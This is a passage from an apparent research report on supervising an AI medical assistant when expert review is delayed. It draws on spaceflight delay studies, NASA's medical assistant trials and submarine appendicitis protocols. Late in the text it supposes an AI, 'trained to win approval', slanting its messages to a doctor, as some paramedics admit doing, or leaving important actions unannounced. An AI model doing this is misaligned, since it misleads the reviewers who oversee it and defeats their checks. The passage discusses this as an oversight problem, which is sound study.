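The AMIE studies couldn't isolate the effect of delay, but spaceflight researchers can come closer. They separate a crew from its experts, delay every message between them by a fixed time, and try to keep the people and the task the same. If the crew then does worse, the delay is the most likely reason.

Astronauts on the space station, in low Earth orbit, talk to doctors on the ground with almost no delay. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) puts the round-trip delay at about 3 seconds for the Apollo missions to the Moon, 5 to 14 seconds for NASA's planned Artemis missions there, and up to 40 minutes for Mars. The Artemis figure is higher than Apollo's because NASA's antenna network adds delay. Some researchers instead estimate 3 to 14 seconds each way for the Moon.

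The crew medical officer provides medical care on board. *The value of a spaceflight clinical decision support system* (Russell, Burian and colleagues, 2023) reports that this is usually an astronaut who isn't a physician and has about 40 hours of medical training. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) during spaceflight* (Hinkelbein, Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimum of 80 hours. Both figures are far below the year of training a submarine corpsman receives, so the crew medical officer is an even closer match than the ship's medic for a weak overseer who is immediately available.

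### Seconds of delay

Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, had a surgeon teach eight premedical students over a video link to stitch a practice pad. The researchers randomly assigned four students, all new to suturing like the rest, to the software's ordinary delay of 0.4 seconds and the other four to a delay of 4 seconds. Five stitches took an average of 791 seconds with the ordinary delay and 1,471 seconds with the longer one.

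The extra 680 seconds equal 170 waits of four seconds. If each wait lasted 20 minutes, they would take more than two days in total. The loss model counted one wait per case, but live teaching can add a wait for every question, correction and request to look again. The students needed less help as they learned. The delayed group took almost five minutes longer on the first stitch, but by the fifth stitch the difference was no longer statistically significant.

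Two raters who didn't know which students had the delay scored the stitching at 6.0 out of 8 without the delay and 4.6 with it. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, but four students per group are too few to show that quality stayed the same. The results are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a loss of about three points.

The surgeon found the delay harder than the students did. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the surgeon's average rose from 47 to 65, and the frustration score rose from 44 to 85. The students' workload scores didn't differ significantly between the groups.

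A delay of seconds may matter less when the expert only has to help someone find a familiar picture. In an experiment by Hurst and others, a one-way delay of 2.5 seconds did not affect an expert's ability to guide novices to usable ultrasound images, according to the NASA review *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025). Hurst and others warned that longer delays could cause trouble, especially in complex procedures.

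Even a delay of a few seconds can be too long to stop a mistake. Parisi and colleagues reviewed transcripts of real missions and considered how a communication delay would have affected them. On Apollo 16, mission control noticed loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told the other astronaut on the surface to secure them before they snagged. With a round-trip delay of 5 to 14 seconds, the warning might have come too late. On Apollo 13, controllers believed that a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, but the normal procedure for transferring navigation data took about 20. They shortened the procedure as they went, while the crew read back each step and asked questions. These are reconstructions on paper, so they show where delay could do harm but not how often it would.

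An AI on board could give this kind of live guidance without delay, which is a strong reason to carry one. The surgeon ashore would then no longer have to teach the medic each step, but would still be too late to stop the medic from taking a wrong step.

### Minutes of delay

*Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) compared mission controllers' work in real time with their work under a one-way delay of 20 minutes during a simulated 21-day mission. The controllers completed every real-time task but left 16.7% of the delayed tasks incomplete (12.5% of the routine tasks and a third of those involving something unexpected). They made errors on six record forms with the delay and on one without it. With the delay, their workload ratings rose by about five points on routine tasks and six on unexpected ones, but their stress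 didn't change significantly.

The study was small. Its percentages are consistent with as few as 30 delayed tasks, only six of them unexpected. But the extra burden on the experts matches Yeam and colleagues' result and a simulation by Frank and others that Karasinski and colleagues describe. In that simulation, the crew's workload fell as the delay grew when they had new tools for coping with it, but the flight controllers' workload rose with or without the tools. A surgeon's catch rate may therefore fall as response time increases, although the two were independent in the loss model.

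The most realistic test took place on the space station. In *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016), three astronauts and 18 ground staff carried out six tasks with normal communication and four with a one-way delay of 50 seconds. According to Karasinski and colleagues, a separate paper on the results found that well-being and communication quality were significantly worse with the delay, and that people linked the delay to stress and frustration.

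These results come from the participants' own ratings, and the two sets of tasks had only the weekly cleaning in common. The delayed tasks included maintaining a spacesuit and loading rubbish into a cargo ship, while three of the others were scientific experiments. The astronauts thought some tasks needed too little conversation to test a delay, and they wanted more complex and urgent ones. NASA's operations staff had chosen 50 seconds as a delay that wouldn't endanger the station. A real crew can safely practise only the delays and tasks that are unlikely to do much harm.

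In NASA's HERA habitat, where volunteers live as a spacecraft crew, Tanaka and others tested whether messages reached the right person. Four out of five messages did so without a delay, and one out of five with a delay of 180 seconds. In a simulated Mars mission of 105 days, crew members' mood improved when they had more freedom to plan their work. But the crew got the delay and the freedom together, so Karasinski and colleagues caution that it is hard to separate their effects. If a ship installed an AI and stopped phoning the surgeon on the same day, it would also be hard to separate the effects of those two changes.

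Delay may also have some benefits. In a laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier, teams took longer to repair system failures when messages were delayed, mainly when they spoke instead of typing. But teams without a delay seemed more prone to incorrect repairs. Perhaps people think more carefully before they act when they can't get an immediate answer, in which case an AI that answers immediately could make them less careful.

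Delay can also change how the experts behave. In a field test of Mars exploration, Stevens and others found that scientists advising explorers made more "frantic" decisions with a one-way delay of five minutes than with a longer one. At five minutes they rushed because they felt they could still influence what the explorers were doing. With the longer delay they accepted that they couldn't, and took a more measured approach. Another study from the same project found little difference between five and ten minutes, so this may not be a general rule. Still, the first finding suggests telling a surgeon plainly whether the reply can affect the first dose or only the next one.

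### Structured messages

Karasinski and colleagues interviewed researchers, support staff and former crew members, who said that as communication delays grow, people switch from voice and video to text and send fewer, longer and more carefully worded messages. Text also gives the crew a record to refer to later.

Mosier and Fischer (2023), in *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, designed rules for such messages, meant to help people keep track of which message answers which and the order in which they were sent. They tested the rules in a laboratory with 24 teams of three and then in simulated missions. Crew members trained in the rules rated their dealings with mission control as highly on delayed days as on normal ones, while untrained crew members rated them considerably lower on delayed days. Mission control complained of tasks done improperly and procedures not followed, and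 said that the delay made it harder to assert authority over the crew.

The ratings measure how well people thought they communicated, which may differ from how well they did the work. But the complaint about authority matters for any arrangement that relies on someone far away to veto actions. Karasinski and colleagues also report that HERA crews ignored messages from mission control that seemed outdated or irrelevant to their current task. A surgeon's veto could easily look outdated to a medic who has moved on to the next step. The surgeon's reply should therefore name the action it forbids and say when the readings it is based on were taken.

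Good wording won't help much if the two sides are focused on different problems. Michigan State University's *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (2026) describes how HERA volunteers worked with people acting as mission control under various delays. The researchers then used the data in a computer model to simulate a larger sample, and concluded that delay harms performance mainly by making it harder for everyone to focus on the same issue at once. On the ship, the surgeon might be writing careful advice about appendicitis when the sailor's main problem has become a reaction to the antibiotic.

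### What nobody has tested

In their review, Karasinski and colleagues coded 52 experiments, but only 15 were both relevant to spaceflight and designed to measure the effects of delay. Only two of those 15 used delays like those expected on the Moon. They call for experiments that isolate the effects of delay and directly compare several delays, including none. NASA's *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* describes one such study, in which pairs of participants work together at delays of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds.

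NASA's flight operations staff consider communication delay a lower priority for Moon missions than for Mars missions. They may be right, but Karasinski and colleagues' interviewees also said that people overestimate how well they can handle delay.

Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, found no experiment on problem-solving at the longest delay expected for Mars, 22 minutes each way. The four papers on problem-solving under Mars-like delays all used five minutes. None of the 32 results in this preliminary review came from a delay of more than 22 minutes each way, so the experiments don't directly measure what happens when the surgeon takes twelve hours to reply.

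### How the useful form of help changes

Parisi and colleagues estimate which powers must move from the ground to the crew as the round-trip communication delay grows. Their thresholds are rough because there is no mission experience with delays beyond three seconds to check them against. The table combines these thresholds with the experiments' results.

| Time until an answer | Example | What distant experts can usefully do | What the people on the spot must do themselves |
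|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Space station | Operate equipment, guide each step, interrupt mistakes | Follow instructions |
| About 3 seconds | Apollo | Guide each step and interrupt most mistakes | Steer and land |
| 5 to 14 seconds | Artemis | Guide slowly | Catch quick mistakes |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Early in a flight to Mars | Send structured messages about the next stage | Make some urgent decisions |
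| 10 to 44 minutes | Mars | Analyse, plan and review | Make all urgent decisions |
| Hours or days | The ship, or Mars during a blackout | Write standing orders beforehand, review afterwards | Apply the orders and judge what they don't cover |

*Decision Freshness Boundaries Under Delayed Supervision in Lunar Surface Operations* calls supervision corrective while it can still improve the immediate action, advisory when it can help only with interpretation and planning, and historical when it mainly describes a situation that has passed. The same reply can be all three for different actions. After twelve hours, the surgeon's reply is historical for the first dose but may still be in time to correct the ship's course.

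Resuscitation shows why the delay has to be compared with the time available. Hinkelbein and colleagues reason that on a flight to Mars an answer would take between 6 and 46 minutes, while successful resuscitation attempts often last under 15. In 15 minutes, the crew might get two answers at the shortest delay and none at the longest. Experts therefore have to help before the emergency, through rules and training.

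The guideline contains several such rules. One standing order depends on the skill of the person present. A rescuer with extensive practice at putting a tube into the windpipe should do so, and anyone else should use a simpler device that sits above the windpipe. All crew members should train on the exact model of defibrillator they will carry, and it should give spoken instructions for each step. No one has yet had to resuscitate anyone in space, so the rules rest on simulations, short flights in weightlessness and expert judgment.

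Getting a usable answer from experts on Earth can take much longer than the signal takes to travel. In *Challenges in Communications for Exploration Class Missions*, Muller, Stratton and colleagues estimated how long a spacecraft at Mars would take to send medical files with current radio technology if medical data got a tenth of the link's capacity. A six-second ultrasound clip would take about a minute and a half, and an hour of ordinary high-definition video would take between six and a half and ten hours, depending on its quality. Experts would then need time to study the material, so Muller and colleagues expect a clinical decision could take hours.

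Better evidence can make the reviewer's answer more reliable but also delay it. The ship's medic should probably send the written findings and a short ultrasound clip at once, then the full video. The surgeon could answer urgent questions from the first message and later use the video to check whether the AI left anything out.

Experts can also build pauses into a long procedure. In NASA's draft plan for treating a kidney stone, the crew medical officer breaks up the stone with focused ultrasound, pausing during the procedure so that experts on the ground can examine progress. This applies hold for review to the stages of a treatment. It works only if the patient is safe during each pause, which may be true when breaking up a kidney stone but isn't true during a resuscitation.

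### Earth-independent medical operations

NASA's plan for medicine far from Earth is called Earth-independent medical operations. *Enabling Human Space Exploration Missions Through Progressively Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO)* (Levin, Steller and colleagues, 2023) reports the definition that 30 specialists worked out over two days in 2022. They described it as a gradual transfer of "medical primacy" from the ground to "space-based assets".

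A flight surgeon on the ground currently manages medical care on the space station, with specialists available within minutes. The crew medical officer mostly carries out instructions from the ground, and a sick astronaut can return to Earth in less than 24 hours. Evacuation from the Moon could take two weeks, and from Mars it could take as long as the mission.

Under the plan, the crew takes over care on board, the response to unexpected illness, and all decisions during a loss of contact. The ground keeps screening, planning and prevention before the flight, and provides specialist advice when there is time for it. The rule in NASA slides is that the crew should use the experts on the ground for any problem that can wait for an answer, because the ground will always have more of them.

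Under this rule, someone has to decide what can wait. If that is the crew medical officer, they must recognise an emergency with only 40 hours of training. If the software decides, it controls when the experts see its work. "Space-based assets" could also mean either the crew or the software. Levin and colleagues describe software that suggests treatments and guides the crew through them, which seems to leave the final decision with a person. But the definition doesn't specify what happens if that person disagrees with the software while the crew can't contact the ground.

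*Surgery in the Next Space Missions* says that the crew medical officer on a long exploration mission must be a physician. This would make the overseer on board fairly strong instead of weak, but the crew would lose that advantage if the physician fell ill. Russell and colleagues point out that even two or three physicians wouldn't cover every specialty, and that medical training takes time away from learning to run the spacecraft.

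Russell and colleagues therefore recommend decision-support software. In their preliminary simulation of a 26-month mission, a crew with roughly the medical skill of today's station crews had up to three deaths. Raising that skill to the level of an experienced physician cut deaths by at least 34%, and skill at diagnosis and decision-making mattered more than manual skill. The simulation doesn't show that a beginner with good software has the skill of an experienced physician, and the experiments with laypeople and chatbots suggest that this is a large assumption.

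They also describe how such software might handle an invented case, in which exercise equipment strikes an astronaut on the chest. The software requests a heart tracing and a blood test, ranks a bruise as the most likely diagnosis, and recommends a painkiller and a cold pack. A flight surgeon and a cardiologist on Earth review the tracing and agree with the plan. Half an hour later, the software asks the patient whether the pain has improved. The patient is now short of breath, and an ultrasound scan points to a collapsed lung. The software recommends oxygen, tells the crew medical officer to wait for advice from the ground, and suggests practising how to release trapped air with a needle in the meantime.

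The case sensibly divides authority by action. The crew gives the painkiller and oxygen at once but only prepares for the needle while waiting. The expert review adds less than it seems to, because the two doctors approve a plan that doesn't deal with the most dangerous injury. They may have seen the data before the lung collapsed, or the data may have shown no sign of it. The follow-up question reveals the problem, and answering it takes no medical knowledge. The ship could have a similar standing order for the medic to ask about the pain every half hour, whatever the AI or surgeon had concluded.

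Parker, Krihak and colleagues (2024), in NASA's *Earth-Independent Medical Operations (EIMO) Concept of Operations (ConOps)*, also include the ship's problem, abdominal pain, among nine scenarios for designing the EIMO system. A later revision, NASA's *Earth-Independent Medical Operations (EIMO) Concept of Operations*, says the system should assist the crew medical officer when support from the ground is unavailable or too slow to be practical.

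### The assistant built by NASA and Google

NASA and Google have built a trial version of such software, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes it as a tool to help astronauts diagnose and treat symptoms when they can't reach doctors on Earth. It is meant for a crew medical officer or flight surgeon.

Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE)*, tested the assistant with a type of medical school exam in which examiners follow a checklist while a student deals with a simulated patient. A volunteer played the crew medical officer. The three examiners were an anaesthesiologist, an obstetrician-gynaecologist, and a former astronaut who specialises in internal medicine. They gave the assistant 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain.

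These figures are exam marks, although The Jerusalem Post reported them as diagnostic accuracy. In an earlier round, Nelson and colleagues' checklist covered the introduction, history, examination, reasoning, treatment and communication. A mark of 74% could mean a correct diagnosis with a poor treatment plan, or a thorough interview that led to the wrong diagnosis. NASA's *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE)* reports that the assistant did better on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes struggled with complex cases. This pattern is worrying when the user can carry out a treatment but can't judge it. The lowest mark was also for flank pain, the complaint closest to the sailor's, since it can come from a kidney stone, which the AI might mistake for appendicitis.

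The examiners' marks correlated at between 0.74 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect correlation, so they tended to give high and low marks in the same places. One examiner could still have been consistently stricter than another. Three complaints are far too few to estimate how often the assistant would be wrong. The tests used versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, models from 2024 that newer ones have long surpassed, so the marks are probably a poor guide to what a current assistant could do. In May 2026, NASA still described the project as a proof of concept, although its developers had connected a portable ultrasound device and demonstrated it during a simulated mission.

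The examiners judged the assistant's recommendations, but the published results don't report what the volunteer would have done with a bad one. This is the main gap in the test, and a better model would raise the marks without filling it. An astronaut with 40 hours of training might give a dangerous dose that an examiner could mark down. The results also don't include a catch rate, a false-alarm rate, or a comparison with a crew medical officer working from a printed manual. They don't show whether a doctor replying after a delay would have corrected the assistant's errors in time.

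The methods for a better test already exist. Researchers could give volunteers about 40 hours of medical training, plant a wrong AI recommendation in some cases, and randomly vary whether a doctor answers in seconds, in 40 minutes or the next day. If 100 volunteers each received one wrong recommendation and about 30% caught it, the researchers could estimate that rate to within about nine percentage points. Comparing the delays would take more people, but it would show whether volunteers question the AI more when they know help is far away, or accept its advice more readily because they have nobody else to ask.

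## Rules and medical records of ships and submarines

Navies and shipping companies have treated real patients under delayed medical supervision for decades, often with longer delays than the space simulations tested. Their experience is good evidence of which arrangements people can work under. It is weaker evidence of which arrangement is safest, because nobody assigned crews to different rules and compared the results.

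### Who decides what

The medic on a US submarine is an enlisted sailor called an independent duty corpsman. *An Overview of the Unique Field of Submarine Medicine* (Beardslee, Lawson and Regis, 2019) describes a 16-month course, after which the corpsman practises at roughly the level of a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Prucka and colleagues give the length of the course as a year. Corpsmen must be able to look after a patient for three days or more with only what the submarine carries.

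The submarine force's medical instruction contains protocols for four problems: kidney stones, suicidal thoughts, acute abdominal pain, and infections of the skin and soft tissue. All four can occur at sea without requiring immediate evacuation, so the corpsman may have to treat the patient for some time. A corpsman who wants advice messages a naval doctor ashore as soon as feasible, and may wait up to 24 hours. The force's senior doctor typically replies within a few hours, but the submarine isn't always able to receive the reply. Until it arrives, the corpsman must keep treating the patient alone, and may act on a wrong diagnosis for a whole day.

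Evacuation decisions follow a different process. When a corpsman asks for an evacuation, the senior doctor advises the submarine's captain and a senior officer at force headquarters on whether it is necessary and how to carry it out. The commanders decide, because they also have to consider the sea, the mission and the danger to other people. Rescuers may have to travel far out into the ocean, and a patient can fall overboard or be crushed while leaving the deck. On a submarine, the AI's two recommendations, to give an antibiotic and to stay on course, would therefore go to different people.

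The qualified reviewer may have little experience. According to Beardslee and colleagues, most of the doctors who supervise corpsmen are on their first tour, usually with one year of training after medical school and a five-month course in undersea medicine. Such a doctor knows more medicine than the corpsman but may never have managed a case of appendicitis without a surgeon nearby.

On a merchant ship without a doctor, an officer treats patients and a doctor ashore advises by telephone, email or radio. Battineni and colleagues note that the captain decides whether to ask for advice. The US FDA's *Prescription Drugs for Ships' Medicine Chests* favours fully equipping ships for emergencies even when they carry no physician, because the officers can get at least some guidance by radio.

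The doctor ashore cannot order the ship to turn around. Under SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, nobody, including the shipowner, may prevent the master from taking a decision the master judges necessary for the safety of life. A master who knows no medicine will usually do what the doctor recommends, so the doctor has much of the real authority despite having no formal authority. But the master can refuse for reasons the doctor can't see, such as a storm between the ship and the nearest port.

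Ambulance services in the United States distinguish two ways a doctor can direct a paramedic. In offline medical direction, the doctor writes protocols and standing orders beforehand and reviews cases afterwards. In online medical direction, the doctor gives orders by radio or telephone while the crew is with the patient. One protocol often uses both, listing some steps that paramedics may take at once and others for which they must call first. Some services also specify what a crew may do if it can't reach the doctor.

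German offshore wind farms use a similar mixture. For *Experiences with the quality of telemedical care in an offshore setting*, Hellfritz, Waschkau and Steinhäuser (2023) interviewed 22 paramedics who work there without a doctor on site. Written procedures cover the most common cases. Paramedics consult a hospital doctor, who is usually still training as a specialist, for advanced treatment, unusual cases and decisions about evacuation.

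| Setting | Who treats the patient | What they may do without asking | Who answers their questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US submarine | Corpsman | Follow the protocols, and provide care until an answer comes | Naval doctor, usually within hours |
| Merchant ship | Ship's officer | Give simple treatment from the medicine chest | Doctor ashore, live or by message |
| Offshore wind farm | Paramedic | Treat common cases under written procedures | Hospital doctor, live |
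| Ambulance | Paramedic | Take the steps that the protocol allows at once | Emergency doctor, live |

### Proceeding unless countermanded

Naval officers also have a standard way to proceed unless countermanded. The US Navy calls it UNODIR ("unless otherwise directed") and calls the broader practice command by negation. It suits a captain who knows the local situation better than the admiral and can't transmit often without revealing the ship's position, but it is unsuitable for a decision such as firing a nuclear weapon, which the officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had to debate among themselves in 1962.

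Silence can mean agreement or a lost message. Suppose the surgeon would object to one plan in ten and replies only to object. If each message has a 90% chance of getting through, the plan and the objection both arrive 81% of the time. When the medic hears nothing, the chance that the surgeon would have objected falls from 10% to about 2%. If only half of the exchanges succeed, it is about 5%, and if the radio is dead, it is still 10%. The medic therefore needs to know whether the link is working. An automatic receipt would at least show that the plan had arrived.

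When the corpsman only asks for advice, the doctor has to work out which decisions are still open. A medic on the ship could ask for advice and also report that the patient got the first dose at noon, that the next is due at eight, and that the ship will leave helicopter range at ten. The surgeon could then see that the ship's course is the most urgent question, answer it in one line, and address the antibiotic in a longer message.

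The practice depends on the subordinate announcing the right things. A captain and an admiral have similar training, and both know which intentions are worth announcing. An AI might announce the antibiotic and treat the course as a detail. A rule listing the actions to announce would take this choice away from the AI, but it wouldn't cover actions its writers didn't foresee.

### Who was aboard

In their review, Prucka and colleagues describe submarines on which a single corpsman provides the care, and they give three figures that make corpsmen's work under these rules look impressive. There were 106 medical emergencies and one evacuation in 100 British missile-submarine patrols, and 14 evacuations in 360 American patrols. Reviewers also judged that corpsmen had prescribed correctly 84% of the time.

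However, the American patrols carried doctors. Tansey, Wilson and Schaefer (1979), in *Analysis of health data from 10 years of Polaris submarine patrols*, studied 885 patrols from 1963 to 1973, including those 360, and reported that physicians on board made all diagnosis and treatment decisions. According to a submariner's recollection published by the Naval Submarine League, each crew took a doctor because the Navy thought these patrols too important to break off for one sick or injured sailor, even in a critical case.

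It is less certain who treated the British patients. Glover and Taylor, who wrote the study (*Journal of the Royal Naval Medical Service*, 1981), were both naval doctors, but that doesn't show whether a doctor was on board. Hornez, Gellie and colleagues (2009), in *Appendicite aiguë et médecins des sous-marins*, say that British and American submarines carry only a paramedic. But *Morbidity rates on Vanguard Class submarines during nuclear deterrent*, a review of 13 years of patrols on Britain's later missile submarines, describes a junior doctor on board with basic surgical tools and no diagnostic equipment.

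| Submarines | Who treated the patients | Evacuations |
|---|---|---|
| US missile submarines, 1963–67 | Doctors | 14 in 360 patrols |
| US missile submarines, to 1973 | Doctors | 26 in 525 patrols |
| British missile submarines, 1968–78 | Uncertain | 1 in 100 patrols |
| British Vanguard class, over 13 years | A junior doctor | About 1 in 15 patrols |
| US submarines in the Atlantic, 1996 | Probably corpsmen | 2.0 per 1,000 person-months |

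The last rate, which Prucka and colleagues take from a study by Sack, would mean about one evacuation for every two patrols of 140 men for 60 days, the size and length that Tansey and colleagues assumed. That is about 14 times the rate in 1963–67. The difference is weak evidence that corpsmen manage far fewer cases than doctors, because the 1996 figure covers submarines in general, and the crew of a missile submarine has a special reason to keep patients aboard. Surfacing for an evacuation gives away the position of a submarine that is meant to stay hidden.

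For the same reason, a low evacuation rate is poor evidence of good care. The crew may have treated people well, or captains may have accepted more risk to the patient than a hospital would. The two British rates both come from missile submarines but differ nearly sevenfold, which chance alone would rarely produce. The later captains may have been more willing to interrupt a patrol, or the earlier crews may have had an unusually lucky decade. A single evacuation in 100 patrols is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 18.

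Some of the 106 British emergencies were also less serious than the word "emergency" suggests. They were conditions that might have put a patient in hospital on land, including 20 cases of appendicitis and 11 of low back pain. Only 12 patients needed a hospital bed when they got home. That is reassuring about their outcomes, but there was no similar group treated in hospital for comparison, so nobody can say how many suffered longer or came closer to dying than they would have ashore.

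The crews were also healthier than most people. Tansey and colleagues found 0.18 new cases of illness per 1,000 person-days on submarines in 1968–73 and 0.43 on surface ships in 1973, and thought stricter medical screening partly explained the difference. They counted only illnesses that kept someone off work for at least a day, and left transfers and deaths out of their tables. A merchant crew with more middle-aged sailors would have more heart disease, but the 885 patrols provide hardly any evidence about it because they had only nine cardiovascular cases.

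In 1996, according to Sack, a surface ship equipped for surgery could have dealt with 63% of submarine evacuations. In many of those cases, better advice from a surgeon or an AI wouldn't have replaced an operating room. In a study of evacuations in 2014 that Beardslee and colleagues cite, about a quarter were for psychiatric reasons and 21% were for injuries, and belly pain was not the main problem.

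The 84% figure does concern corpsmen. It comes from *Prescription medication use aboard US submarines during periods underway* (2002), in which reviewers scored each prescription on several aspects and found no fault in 84% of them. The faults in the other 16% could range from the wrong drug to a small flaw in the instructions. Drugs against infection, which include the antibiotics for appendicitis, did worse than average. A prescription can also suit the recorded diagnosis when that diagnosis is wrong.

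Even a perfect score, let alone 84%, wouldn't show how often a ship's medic would catch an AI system's mistakes. The corpsmen chose these drugs themselves, mostly for familiar complaints. Choosing a decongestant correctly is a different skill from noticing that an AI system's confidently worded recommendation names the wrong antibiotic.

### Appendicitis without a surgeon

Appendicitis is the clearest case of qualified people choosing a treatment in advance for use by someone who can't provide the usual one, which is surgery to remove the appendix. Nobody on an American submarine today is competent to do that surgery, although a pharmacist's mate performed it on the USS Seadragon in 1942. A submarine doctor, Bruce Rice, proposed a non-surgical protocol in 1964. A later US version, which Hornez and colleagues describe, consists of a tube through the nose into the stomach, bed rest, intravenous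 fluids and two antibiotics.

Groetsch and Shaughnessy (2001), in *Medical Management of Acute Appendicitis*, report how this worked for a 22-year-old on a US submarine. Nausea, chills and pain in the lower right of his belly had woken him. The medical department diagnosed appendicitis, started two antibiotics under the established protocol and requested an evacuation. The staff kept examining his belly while they waited. He reached hospital three days after the pain began, and surgeons removed an inflamed, pus-filled appendix. He went home two days later.

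Here the standing order allowed treatment to begin at once, and the surgeons checked the diagnosis three days later by looking at the appendix. The crew didn't treat the antibiotics as a reason to stay at sea. Groetsch and Shaughnessy regard them as a way to keep a patient safe until surgery, not as a replacement for it. The ship's AI recommended the same drugs for the opposite purpose, to keep the ship on course.

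One success is weak evidence of how often the protocol fails. Groetsch and Shaughnessy also cite a review of nine submariners with appendicitis, all of whom responded well to antibiotics, but nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. Hornez and colleagues report that all 20 British patients received antibiotics and one got worse and had to leave. At the 15% failure rate that Prucka and colleagues give for submariners, a group of 20 would have at most one failure about 18% of the time, so the British result doesn't contradict that rate.

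Trials on land give similar figures. In a Swedish trial that Hornez and colleagues cite, 18 of 128 patients given antibiotics (14%) needed surgery within a week because they weren't improving. The illness can also come back after successful treatment. Prucka and colleagues put total failures at about 30% within a year and as high as 40% after five years. On a ship four days from port, most of the later failures would happen after the patient had reached a surgeon, so they matter less there than for a crew on its way to Mars.

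If the antibiotics fail early, however, the medic has a patient who needs an operation and no protocol for providing one. The standing order therefore needs a second part that defines failure to improve and requires the medic to call for help when it happens. The surgeon should then reconsider the diagnosis rather than assume that the patient has appendicitis and needs a stronger drug. Suppose an AI diagnoses appendicitis in 100 sailors and is wrong about ten of them. Antibiotics fail in about 13 or 14 of the 90 who have it. If none of the other ten improves either, about 43% of the sailors who are still ill have something else. This is an upper limit, because some of the ten would probably recover on their own.

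Submarine records can't show how often the diagnosis was wrong, because a patient who recovers on antibiotics keeps his appendix and nobody examines it. According to Hornez and colleagues' figures, appendicitis was about three times as common per person on the British patrols as on the French ones, where doctors operated. Some of the British patients may have had other illnesses that went away on their own, which would make the antibiotics look more effective than they were. But American rates were close to the French ones, even though American submarine doctors had also been using antibiotics, so this can't be a general explanation.

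### The French choice

French missile submarines stay at sea for about 70 days and are not allowed to send messages to shore, so no one ashore can review medical decisions until the patrol ends. The navy compensates by putting more skilled medical staff on board. Each submarine has a doctor, a nurse anaesthetist and a sick bay that the crew can convert into an operating room. From the early 1970s until 2008, these doctors removed 34 appendixes. Three of those patients, including a submarine's doctor, were evacuated.

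Hornez and colleagues concluded that the doctors should not switch to antibiotics. An evacuation takes 48 to 72 hours at best, and they thought peritonitis or severe sepsis after a failed treatment could be catastrophic. Operating early seemed safer to them than operating later on a much sicker patient. They judged a failure rate of 15 to 20% unacceptable, but the US Navy accepts about the same rate because its corpsmen have no better treatment to offer.

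The French record isn't clearly better. Three evacuations in 34 cases is 9%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 24%. The 9% and the 15% also measure different things, since a patient can do badly after an operation without leaving the submarine. The comparison does show that a standing order has to fit the person who will carry it out. The American antibiotic order would leave a French submarine's surgeon unused, and the French order would be dangerous on an American submarine, which has no surgeon.

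An AI could make this mistake if its knowledge came mainly from hospitals. It might recommend surgery, which would be the right treatment in a hospital, to a medic who couldn't perform it. It would need to know what the medic can do and what equipment works.

French doctors do use antibiotics first for one complication, an abscess around the appendix. The treatment succeeds in about 93% of these cases in hospitals, and operating can mean removing part of the bowel. Hornez and colleagues require the doctor to confirm the abscess by examination and ultrasound, and to have the skill and equipment to drain it through the skin if the antibiotics fail. Their rule includes a fallback that the person present can carry out, which the American protocol can't include.

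Hornez and colleagues also say that an ultrasound scan should not overturn a diagnosis based on the examination and blood tests. They cite studies in which scans done by surgeons or emergency doctors detected 98% of appendicitis cases but also gave a positive result in 27% of people without the disease. If 30 of 100 sailors with belly pain had appendicitis, the scan would detect about 29 of those cases but also give a positive result for about 19 sailors without it, so about 40% of the positive results would be false. Qualified people could set a similar limit for the ship's AI, so that treatment is never based on an ultrasound image alone.

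### What reaches the doctor ashore

Much of the evidence for appendicitis comes from touch. According to Hornez and colleagues, 96% of patients with appendicitis have typical pain together with guarding, a reflex in which the muscles tighten when someone presses on the lower right of the belly. This combination is absent in 72% of people without appendicitis. A surgeon ashore can't feel the patient's belly and has to rely on the medic, who may not know how hard to press or may mistake a patient's nervous tensing for guarding. The medic will then report only that the belly was tender.

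The paramedics whom Hellfritz and colleagues interviewed described similar losses. The doctor couldn't touch the patient, the conversation was short, and sometimes the paramedic and patient shared no language. The paramedic often acted as the doctor's senses and the patient's translator, since the doctor and patient might never speak. But some paramedics said that with a good connection the consultation was much like one in person, so the loss probably depends on the patient's complaint.

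Photographs can supply some of what is missing, and services at sea increasingly use them. But even for skin disease, where a picture should help most, one study of 420 marine workers in Battineni and colleagues' review found remote management insufficient. The review included only nine studies and noted that little research has evaluated medical advice at sea, although ships have had it for more than a century. These services handle thousands of cases but can rarely tell how often their advice was right, because the patient goes home from a distant port and the doctor doesn't hear what happened.

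Some paramedics also leave out information deliberately. Several said that the doctor's decision depended mainly on how they told the story, and some admitted using this to get approval for a plan they had already made. One said that he described events exactly as they happened if he wanted a patient evacuated, and chose words that would make evacuation seem unnecessary if he wanted the patient to stay. Another, when he disagreed with the doctor, contacted a different one he knew.

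In such cases the paramedic has made the decision, although the doctor still has the power to authorise it. A surgeon who approves whatever the sender wants catches almost none of the sender's errors. In the loss model, holding treatment for such an answer would still add 12 units of loss from delay and would prevent almost nothing. Waiting would be worse than acting at once, and everyone would believe that a surgeon had checked the case.

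These paramedics seem to have meant well. They wanted to spare patients and employers unnecessary evacuations, which they thought hospital doctors ordered too readily. An AI trained to win approval could do the same when it drafts the message. Sending the first surgeon's refusal with any request for a second opinion would at least make it harder to keep asking until someone gives a favourable answer.

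The interviews also show that paramedics sometimes consult doctors when they don't need medical advice. Paramedics said they called for legal protection, even when they felt able to treat the patient alone, and sometimes called after the treatment was over. Some didn't know who would be liable if something went wrong, or whether a doctor had delegated a procedure to them or only recommended it. The doctors had similar worries, and the paramedics thought doctors preferred evacuation in doubtful cases partly to protect themselves.

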